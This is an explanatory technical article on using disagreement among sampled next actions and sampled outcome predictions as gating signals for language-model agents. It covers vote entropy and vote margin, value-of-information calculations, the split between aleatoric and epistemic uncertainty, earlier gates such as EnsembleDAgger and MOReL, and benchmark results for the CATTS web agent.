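# Disagreement Among Sampled Next Actions and Among Sampled Outcome Predictions as Gating Signals for Language-Model Agents

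## What does an agent sample, and how does disagreement become a decision?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link, running a command, or querying a database. After each action, the program returns the result to the model as text, and the model chooses the next action. A task can take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Developers would therefore like a warning before the agent takes a step that is likely to be a mistake.

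A developer can get a gating signal by sending the model exactly the same situation several times and comparing the replies. If the replies agree, the agent goes ahead; if they differ, something else happens first. Two questions are worth repeating in this way. The spread of answers to "what should be done next?" is *next-action disagreement*. The spread of answers to "what will happen if this is done?", asked about one fixed action, is *outcome disagreement*.

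### The agent loop

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses flight booking as its running example. A traveller writes a request. The agent asks for a user ID, calls a function that looks the traveller up in a database, receives the record, and continues until it has made a booking or the traveller ends the conversation. Everything the agent does, including asking the traveller a question, counts as an action, and everything it gets back counts as an observation.

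The *history* is the record of the agent's observations $o$ and actions $a$. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Each turn of the loop adds one action and one observation to the end. Most agents also write out some reasoning before they act. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) credits this alternation of free-text reasoning and tool calls to ReAct, a 2023 method by Yao and colleagues.

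The two questions correspond to two roles. A *policy* takes the history and the task and gives a probability to each possible next action. A *world model*, in the sense that matters here, takes the history plus one chosen action and gives a probability to each possible next observation, without carrying the action out. (Zhu points out that people use "world model" for many other things, video generators among them.) The roles fit together by the ordinary rule for joint probabilities, with $g$ for the task:

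$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g) \times p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

Next-action disagreement measures the spread of the first factor, the policy $\pi$, and outcome disagreement measures the spread of the second, the world model. Oh and colleagues formalize this split.

One language model can both choose actions and predict their outcomes if it has learned to continue transcripts in which actions and observations alternate. Its continuation is a choice when the transcript stops where an action should come, and a forecast when the transcript stops just after an action. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the same model parameters handle both predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes examples of forecasting. In one, the agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work through memory use and array sizes to predict the out-of-memory error that follows.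 In another, the agent taps a button on an Android phone, and the model predicts the next screen.

Such forecasts can sound right but be wrong. Zhu cautions that ordinary language-model training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) argues that the true state of a realistic environment may be too large to write down, so the prompt can lack facts that determine what happens next.

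*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose policy and world model are two small add-ons to a single 4-billion-parameter model. At each step in a text-based household game, the policy samples four actions, and the world model predicts what would follow each distinct one. In one diagnostic, its predictions exactly matched the real observation in 99.7% of cases where the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but in 26% of cases where the action revealed objects the agent had not seen. The world model makes only one prediction per action, always choosing the most likely wording. The system's samples could therefore be used to measure next-action disagreement at every step, but not outcome disagreement, which requires several predictions for the same action.

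### Why the replies differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number $z_i$, the logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A formula in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows how these numbers become probabilities:

$$P(i, T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a weighted random choice. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely draw early in a reply can turn "book the flight" into "ask about the layover".

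At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated replies to the same prompt should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice they are not quite identical. A provider's servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests or the particular chip slightly changes the computed token probabilities. This variation is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling because it changes a token only when two candidates are almost equally likely.

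The best sampling temperature is not settled. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled answers to trivia questions and found that disagreement predicted wrong answers best at a temperature of 0.5, because lower settings gave too little variety and higher ones gave too many bad answers. In a follow-up, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a temperature of 1 and found the method fairly insensitive to such details. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts sampling parameters, so its users get only the variety that the default settings produce.

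The developer can resample both the reasoning and the action, or keep one piece of reasoning and resample only the action that follows it. Resampling only the action will usually produce less disagreement, because the reasoning has often already determined the action.

Comparing samples has two advantages over using the token probabilities a model already computes. First, anyone who can call a model can compare its replies, whereas Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently return token probabilities. Second, token probabilities apply to the wording of a reply, which mostly doesn't matter.

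### Grouping the replies

Differently worded replies can propose the same thing, so replies must be sorted into *clusters*, groups that count as the same action or the same outcome, before they are counted. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate websites, first parses each reply into a structured command, such as a click or a typed entry. A language model then merges commands that differ only in wording, such as the final answers "N/A" and "Not found".

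For plain sentences, Kuhn and colleagues put two answers into one cluster if each implies the other, given the question. A small model trained to recognise implication judges this. On 300 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. The test can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a satellite television service that launched in 1998. Some sampled answers gave only the year and others gave 1 October 1998, so the method put them in separate clusters and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

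Sampled actions are harder to compare than sampled sentences. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to a service may return different results if something changed in between. Whether two clicks are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do, and no general-purpose test of sentence meaning can determine that.

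Predicted outcomes are also hard to cluster, because an observation can be a whole web page. Gao and colleagues note that opening a cabinet may produce a long list of objects irrelevant to the task, while heating a mug produces one short line that determines whether the task can succeed. Clustering predictions by overall similarity would treat differences in the list as large and differences in the short line as small. The clustering has to compare the part of each prediction that matters to the task, such as whether a booking went through.

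### Counting the votes

Once the samples are in clusters, each one is a vote. Let $p(c)$ be the share of samples in cluster $c$. *Vote entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

which is zero when all samples agree and grows as they spread out. *Vote margin* is the share of the largest cluster minus the share of the second largest. It is 1 when all agree and 0 when the top two tie.

If we sample the flight-booking agent's next action five times, it might choose to book the 9:40 flight in three samples and to ask the traveller whether a layover would be acceptable in the other two. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367$, or about 0.67 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The margin is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. We can also hold the action "book the 9:40 flight" fixed and sample five forecasts of its result. If three are of a confirmation page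 and two are of an error because the fare has expired, the entropy and margin are the same, but they now measure outcome disagreement.

With five samples only seven splits are possible:

| Votes per cluster | Vote entropy (nats) | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0 |

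Entropy and margin sometimes rank cases differently. A 3–1–1 split is more uncertain than a 3–2 split by entropy, because the samples are spread over three options instead of two, but less uncertain by margin, because the top option leads by two samples instead of one.

Five samples also give only a rough estimate of disagreement. If the model would choose one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the chance that all five samples agree is $0.8^5 + 0.2^5$, or about 33%. The entropy of the sample is then zero, even though the model's choices vary.

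These scores derive from *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 for question answering. It measures entropy over meanings instead of exact wordings. In their example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with three possible replies, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the replies are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two share a meaning, so their probabilities add up to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

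The original version adds up the model's own probabilities within each cluster. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each cluster instead, and it worked about as well. The discrete version has the same formula as vote entropy, except that it clusters answers rather than actions.

The idea rests on the observation that a model's answers tend to vary more when it is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each trivia question and found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by errors they call confabulations, which are arbitrary, so another random draw gives a different answer. But a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it every time, and the entropy will be zero.

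### The gate

A *gate* turns an uncertainty score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold $\tau$. The agent proceeds if the score is at or below $\tau$, and otherwise does something else first. Lee and colleagues use either the vote entropy or one minus the vote margin as the score, and their agent carries out the action with the most votes when the score is below the threshold.

The choice of score can reverse the decision. With $\tau$ set to 0.7 for both gates, the entropy gate allows a 3–2 split (0.67) and stops a 3–1–1 split (0.95), while the margin gate stops the 3–2 split (0.8) and allows the 3–1–1 split (0.6). The base of the logarithm can also change the decision. In base 2, even a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72, so a threshold of 0.7 copied from a program that uses natural logarithms may stop every step on which a single vote differs.

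The designer chooses what the agent does when disagreement exceeds the threshold. The mildest response is more computation. Lee and colleagues call the same model again with the current page and one action from each cluster, and the model picks one of those actions. Another response is to call a tool, as in UALA, a 2024 system that Lin and colleagues describe, which answers a question directly when its confidence is high enough and otherwise starts using tools.

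The agent can also pass the decision to another model or a person, which is called *deferral*. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and when the uncertainty is high, a large model reasons from scratch and supplies the action instead. *ReDAct* computes its uncertainty score from token probabilities, but the same rule works with votes. Alternatively, the agent can ask a person a question and still make the decision itself, as when a coding agent asks what an unclear instruction means. The last option is *abstention*, in which the agent does nothing.

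A single disagreement score cannot show which response is right. Lin and colleagues note that an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but search for a missing fact, and that both situations can produce the same entropy. The threshold for the score also has to be set separately. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8, and other researchers derive one from labelled examples by conformal prediction.

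### Scoring the score

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct case. Suppose an agent took five steps with these vote entropies:

- Mistaken steps: 0.95 and 0.50
- Correct steps: 0, 0 and 0.67

A mistake can be paired with a correct step in six ways, and the mistake has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. Ties count as half, and they will be common because five votes allow only seven possible scores. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and question sets, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

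AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC does not indicate where to set the threshold or how often the gate would stop the agent unnecessarily.

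## How does uncertainty about what to do differ from uncertainty about what will happen?

An agent can be sure which step to take next but unsure what that step will cause, or undecided between two steps whose effects it can predict. A gate that treats these situations alike will interrupt harmless choices and let dangerous ones through.

### Adding up a trajectory's uncertainty

Oh and colleagues write the uncertainty $U$ of a trajectory of $T$ turns as a sum:

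$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i) \,\big]$$

$A_i$ is the action at turn $i$, and $O_i$ is the observation that follows it. $E_i$ is the state of the environment, which consists of the log of everything exchanged so far, which the agent can read, and the contents of the system's database, which the agent can look up only through tool calls.

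The term $U(E_0, O_0)$ covers the task and the user's opening request. It is large when a traveller asks for "a flight to London" and small when the traveller names a specific flight. The two terms in the bracket recur at every turn. $U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1})$ is the uncertainty about which action the policy will choose. Next-action disagreement estimates this directly, because the samples come from the policy. $U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)$ is the uncertainty about what the environment will return. Outcome disagreement estimates this less directly, because the samples come from a world model rather than the environment. For instance, Oh and colleagues found that an agent's model and the model simulating a customer assigned quite different probabilities to the customer's messages.

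The terms add up because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and entropy is an average of negative logarithms. The state adds no further term after the start because Oh and colleagues assume that a fixed rule updates it.

The flight-booking agent chose to book the 9:40 flight in three samples and to ask about a layover in the other two, so the action term is 0.673 nats. Forecasts of the booking's result also split 3–2, which gives another 0.673 nats. If the traveller's reply to the question is entirely predictable, the observation term, which averages over the possible actions, is $0.6 \times 0.673 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.404$, and the turn adds 1.077 nats to the total. A gate on outcome disagreement should use the 0.673 for the booking's result alone, because the agent is about to make the booking.

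There is a catch in the observation term. It is conditional on the full state, including the database. If the fare has already expired in the airline's records, the booking is certain to fail and the term is zero. The agent cannot see those records, so its forecasts still split. What repeated forecasts can estimate is the spread given only the history $h$ and the action $a$:

$$H(O \mid h, a) = H(O \mid h, a, E) + I(O; E \mid h, a)$$

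The last term is the *mutual information* between outcome and state, which is how much seeing the full state would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Lin and colleagues give a version of the sum that conditions every term on the history, and this is the version sampling can approximate.

Neither action entropy nor outcome entropy determines the other. An agent told to draw a raffle winner from six names has one obvious command to run, so its action entropy is zero, but its outcome entropy is $\ln 6$, or 1.79. If an agent has to create two empty folders and is equally likely to start with either, its action entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and its outcome entropy is zero.

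Adding up the action entropies without the observations also gives the wrong total, as Lin and colleagues point out, because later choices depend on what the agent has seen. Suppose an agent checks whether a server is up, then deploys a program if it is and waits if it isn't, and both states are equally likely. Each choice is certain given the history, so the action entropies add up to zero. But nobody can tell before the run starts whether the agent will deploy, and that uncertainty (0.69 nats) comes entirely from the observation.

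Even when an agent reasons about consequences, disagreement among its sampled next actions may not reflect its uncertainty about those consequences. Lin and colleagues describe work by Singh and others (2026), which found that an agent's stated beliefs can fail to match its actions over a long task.

### Freeing disk space

Suppose a user tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The developer samples five next actions, then five predicted outcomes for each distinct action.

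In case A, all five samples propose deleting the build cache, a folder of temporary files that speeds up compiling. In three of the five predicted outcomes, nothing is lost. In the other two, a running job fails because it needs the files. Next-action disagreement is zero and outcome disagreement is 0.67 nats.

In case B, three samples propose measuring the size of each folder and two propose listing the largest files. Both commands only read the disk. For each command, all five predictions are that it will print a report and change nothing. Next-action disagreement is 0.67 and outcome disagreement is zero.

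Two more combinations complete the table:

| | Outcome predictions agree | Outcome predictions split |
|---|---|---|
| Next actions agree | All five samples list the largest folders, and all predictions are of a harmless report. The agent proceeds. | Case A: delete the build cache, with no loss or a failed job. The agent should find out more first. |
| Next actions split | Case B: two harmless read commands. The agent can run either. | Three samples delete old logs and two delete old backups. For each, predictions split between no loss and the loss of something the user needs. The agent should ask or hold back. |

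A gate that uses only next-action disagreement, with a threshold of 0.5 nats, wrongly stops the agent in case B and wrongly lets it continue in case A.

The developer has to cluster the predictions separately for each action. In case B the two commands print different reports, so pooling all ten predictions would produce two clusters and make the model look uncertain about the consequences when it isn't.

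Sometimes only one of the competing actions has uncertain consequences. An agent might sample five actions, three that delete the old logs and two that compress them. If its outcome predictions disagree only about deletion, it can compress the logs and continue, even though a majority vote would have chosen deletion.

### When is it worth finding out?

A gate should stop the agent when resolving the uncertainty could change its choice and the expected improvement outweighs the effort of resolving it. Decision theorists call that expected improvement the *value of information*. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the idea from 1960s work by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Howard, and apply it to language-model agents that can ask a user questions.

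Their agent has a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each way things might be. $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under that belief. A question $q$ has several possible answers $y$, and each would change the belief to some $b_y$. The value of the question is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks if this exceeds $c$, the cost of a question, and otherwise acts on what it already believes.

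In case A, suppose freeing the space is worth 10, a deletion that makes a job fail is worth −100, and asking the user a question is worth −2. If the predicted shares are right, deleting the cache at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 100 = -34$. Doing nothing is worth 0, so $V(b)$ is 0. If the user's answer settles whether a job needs the cache, the agent will delete the cache with probability 0.6 and leave it alone otherwise, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. Subtracting 2 for the question makes asking first worth 4, the best of the three options.

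In case B, an answer could only make the agent switch from one harmless command to another. That switch has no value, so asking is a net loss of 2.

The same arithmetic gives a general rule for case A. If the chance of a failed job is $q$, deleting is worth $10(1-q) - 100q$ and asking is worth $10(1-q) - 2$. Asking beats deleting when $100q$ is more than 2, so when $q$ is above 2%. It beats doing nothing when $10(1-q)$ is more than 2, so when $q$ is below 80%. Taking the share of votes as the chance of failure gives:

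| Predictions of failure | Vote entropy (nats) | Delete now | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.50 | −12 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.67 | −34 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.67 | −56 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.50 | −78 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | −100 | −2 | 0 |

Entropy is zero whether all the sampled predictions are of success or all are of failure, but the agent should delete the cache only if they predict success. Entropy is 0.50 whether one or four of the five samples predict failure, but asking is worth 6 with one and nothing with four.

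Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. Suppose the failed job would restart by itself, so that deleting the cache while a job needed it was worth −1 instead of −100. The 3–2 split would still have an entropy of 0.67, but deleting at once would now be worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 1 = 5.6$, more than the 4 from asking. No entropy threshold can therefore give the right decision in both versions.

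Because the range from 2% to 80% is wide, the predicted shares can be far off without changing the decision. But five samples are too few to check the lower limit reliably. If the world model predicts failure 10% of the time, all five samples will miss it 59% of the time, and the agent will then delete the cache. To be 95% confident that the model predicts failure less than 2% of the time, a developer would need 149 predictions in a row without a failure. Even then, the real risk might differ from what the model tends to predict.

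The value of asking also falls quickly as the user's answers become less reliable. Suppose the user is right nine times out of ten, whether or not the cache is safe to delete. The user will correctly say "safe to delete" with probability 0.54 and wrongly say it with probability 0.04. Following that advice is worth $0.54 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 100 = 1.4$, too little to justify asking, so the agent should leave the cache alone without asking. With these stakes, asking is worthwhile only if the user is right more than about 91% of the time.

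Next-action disagreement can matter even when the outcomes are clear, unlike in case B. Suppose the flight agent's samples split 3–2 between the 9:40 and the 11:15 because it is unclear which flight the traveller wants, and every forecast for either flight is of a confirmation page. If the right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one −20, booking the 9:40 is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$, while asking first is worth $10 - 2 = 8$. Next-action disagreement is the useful signal here because the forecasts cover what the airline's website will do but not whether the traveller will be happy with the result.

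An answer can also matter because it gives permission. In the framework of *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's belief, what the user has authorised, or the value of later actions. A user who replies "go ahead" may make the deletion acceptable without changing what the agent believes about the cache.

An agent can also learn from acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes in an action's value the reward the agent can expect from trying again after the user corrects it. When mistakes are easy to correct, the agent therefore has less reason to ask first.

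Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information rule with a gate that had the model keep asking questions until its stated confidence passed a threshold. One guessing game mixed animal identification, where a correct answer scored 1, with medical diagnosis, where it scored 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The threshold applied to stated confidence rather than disagreement among samples, but a fixed threshold on vote entropy also leaves out the stakes.

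Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from agents in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They ran agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and replayed each run up to a chosen point. From there they tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where a learned failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of the points and quitting was best at 48%. A high score was a good reason not to let the agent continue, but it was almost no help in choosing between handing over and quitting.

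Adjusting such a score to match the true failure rate doesn't help, because it leaves the cases in the same order. Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it got no better. When they trained the predictor to estimate the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure, with everything else unchanged, the average shortfall from the best decision fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

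Those comparisons used an ideal expert. A further test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 instead. A controller trained on the results of handovers handed over in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while a controller triggered by predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the size of the benefit depends on how often the intervention can rescue a failing run.

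Interrupting an agent can also do harm beyond the effort of asking a question. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interventions by a critic model made agents worse at tasks where they usually succeeded. Where they usually failed, the gains were only about 1 to 3 percentage points. If an intervention rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed and ruins 10% of those that would have succeeded, it helps on balance only when $0.3p > 0.1(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of failure without the intervention. This requires $p$ to be above 25%. The study recommends running a small pilot before deployment to measure how often interventions rescue runs and how often they ruin them.

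### Randomness and ignorance

Asking was worthwhile in case A because it could supply missing information. Outcome predictions can also disagree because the environment is random, so that even someone with full knowledge of its present state could not predict the result. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and they call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic*.

Suppose jobs on the server start at unpredictable moments, and any that start during the deletion will fail. The predictions might split 3–2, as before. But the user doesn't know when the next job will start either, so asking cannot change the shares. Asking is now worth −2 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should do nothing, even though the samples and the stakes are the same as in the original case A.

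Lin and colleagues give a standard formula for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. It requires a range of plausible models, with parameters $\theta$, that each predict an outcome $y$ from an input $x$:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The left side is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The right side splits this into the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which represents randomness, and the disagreement between models, which represents ignorance.

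If five models of the server each give a 60% chance of no loss and a 40% chance of a failed job, the total entropy is 0.67 nats, and all of it comes from randomness. If instead three models are certain of no loss and two are certain of a failed job, the average prediction and total entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from ignorance.

Lin and colleagues explain that when the formula is applied to a single model, such as a deployed language model, it attributes all the uncertainty to randomness, even when the model lacks a fact. Drawing more samples from the model doesn't fix this, because it only improves the estimate of total uncertainty.

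Researchers have tried several substitutes for comparing a range of models. One is to train several small add-ons to the same language model and compare their predictions. Another, by Yadkori and others (2024), puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt and asks again. Answers that reflect real randomness should be independent of one another, so if earlier answers influence later ones, that is a sign of ignorance. Ahdritz and others (2024) found that small classifiers applied to a model's internal states could separate inherently unanswerable questions from those a larger model could answer. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

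A simpler option is for the agent to check. Listing the running processes takes almost no effort and may show whether a job is using the cache. Checking can even reduce uncertainty that seems random. Lin and colleagues give the example of an unreliable service, whose errors are noise to the agent at that step, though the agent can repeat the query or check another source. The important question for a gate is whether an available check would reduce the uncertainty with acceptable effort.

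Disagreement among sampled next actions is similarly ambiguous. The samples may differ because the model is uncertain which action is right or, as Oh and colleagues note, because several actions are right.

### Two earlier gates

Both kinds of gate appeared in robotics and reinforcement learning before developers applied them to language-model agents. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) used disagreement about actions in imitation learning, in which a "novice" learns to copy an expert's actions. Letting the novice act during training takes it into new situations, where it can learn more, but the novice may also crash the robot.

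Their novice was an ensemble of neural networks trained separately for the same job. It could act only if the variance of the networks' proposed actions was below one threshold and the average of those actions was within another threshold of the expert's action. Otherwise the expert acted.

Menda and colleagues treated high variance as a sign that the situation was unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. They reasoned that experts avoid states close to failure, so the training data contain few of them. They tested each condition separately on a simulated pendulum, with both set to accept the same number of states. The variance condition accepted states close to those in the training data. The distance condition also accepted scattered states where the novice happened to agree with the expert. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses the two-threshold rule as its baseline.

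The method assumes that the expert has essentially one preferred action in each state. That assumption fails in Case B, where the agent has two good commands, so its samples vary even though there is no danger.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used disagreement about outcomes. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try actions in the real environment, so they practise in a learned model of it. The policy may then learn actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

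To prevent this, Kidambi and colleagues trained four models of the environment from different random starting points. For each state $s$ and action $a$, they took the largest distance between any two models' predictions of the next state:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert$$

If the models' predictions disagreed by more than a threshold, the imagined run moved to a state called HALT, which had a large penalty and no exit. The policy therefore learned to avoid actions that led to such disagreement. This gate works only during training, and nothing checks the finished agent's actions.

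The agents improved almost steadily with the safeguard, but without it their performance in several simulated robot tasks could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of training. MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the canonical method of its kind.

Each of MOReL's four models predicts a range of possible next states, but the distance compares only the centres of those ranges. If all four predicted the same wide range, the distance would be close to zero and the imagined run would continue. The gate therefore responds to a lack of knowledge rather than to randomness, which it can do because the four models were trained separately. Five forecasts sampled from one language model vary for both reasons, so applying MOReL's rule to them would also stop the agent before an event that is well understood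 but random, such as a coin toss.

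## How does disagreement among next actions direct extra computation or a stronger model?

When an agent's sampled next actions disagree, the agent can use more computation to choose among them or pass the choice to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues' web agent, CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling), calls the same model again to choose among the sampled actions. *ReDAct* passes the step to a larger model, although its gate uses token probabilities instead of votes.

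### Majority voting

CATTS runs on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. At each step the model receives a simplified copy of the web page, writes its reasoning and issues one of eight commands, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or finishing with an answer. Lee and colleagues tested the agent mainly on two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which typically take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks whether the agent completed each one. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Runs average 17.4 steps, and another AI model judges whether they succeeded.

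They began without a gate. The agent sampled $N$ actions at every step, grouped them into clusters and carried out the most common one:

| Actions sampled per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
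| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, the success rate stopped improving after 10 samples. On Online-Mind2Web, it fell by a third as the number of samples rose from 1 to 20, even though the agent used 21 times as many tokens.

Lee and colleagues think the likely cause of the fall is *vote splitting*, in which votes for equivalent actions are counted separately. Suppose the right action is to search for a product. The model words the search one way in 30% of samples and another way in 30%, and it clicks a wrong link in the other 40%. A single sample is right 60% of the time. But if the two wordings count separately, the wrong link gets the most votes on average, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to win.

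CATTS uses a language model to merge equivalent actions before counting votes. On GoBrowse, a third benchmark with 341 easier tasks, success without merging fell from 83.3% with one sample to 80.1% with 32. With eight samples, merging raised success from 83.3% to 84.5%. With 16 samples, success with merging was 82.1%, still lower than with a single sample. The merging model compares only typed text, searches and final answers that apply to the same page element, and it is instructed to keep doubtful cases apart, so votes for two links to the same product page would still be counted separately.

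Extra votes can also reduce accuracy even when the clusters are perfect, because they make a common mistake more likely to win. If the model chooses the right action 40% of the time and one particular wrong action 60% of the time, a majority of five samples is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 20 only about 19%. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting on the final answers of repeated runs raised agents' accuracy by at most 2 points. It attributes the small gain to systematic errors, in which an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path.

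Samples from the same step also share everything that came before it, including any misunderstanding. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) drew 16 actions at each step from agents that repair software. They measured how similarly the model's internal "experts", sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens, had processed the actions, rather than counting votes. They then compared pairs of actions from the same step, one leading to a successful repair and the other to a failure. The successful action was more like its neighbours in 69% of pairs among the shorter actions, but in only 52% among the longer ones, close to the 50% expected by chance.

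### Calling an arbiter

Instead of counting votes, an agent can use an extra call to the same model to choose among the clusters. Lee and colleagues call the model in this role the *arbiter*. It writes a short argument before it picks an action.

With five samples per step, using an arbiter at every step raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. On WebArena-Lite it made almost no difference, with 42.8% against 42.4% for majority voting. Voting among ten arbiters at each step raised success to 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 44.6% on WebArena-Lite, but used about twice as many tokens. With 20 arbiters, success was lower than with ten on both benchmarks.

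CATTS calls the arbiter only when the vote entropy or margin shows enough disagreement, which happened on roughly 40–60% of steps in the experiments. Otherwise the agent carries out the majority action. These are the results with five samples per step, using the threshold that worked best for each gate:

| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
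|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Gate on vote entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| Gate on vote margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

Lee and colleagues picked the best thresholds after seeing the results, so the scores at those thresholds overstate the method's gain. The seven margin thresholds they tried on WebArena-Lite average 45.6%, which is 3.2 points above majority voting, while the best threshold is 5.5 points above it.

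Even the differences between thresholds may be mostly chance. Under Lee and colleagues' definition of the margin, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are equivalent when there are five votes. Both let a 4–1 majority go ahead and send a 3–1–1 split to the arbiter. Yet runs succeeded on 45.5% of tasks with 0.4 and 47.9% with 0.5, a gap of four tasks out of 165.

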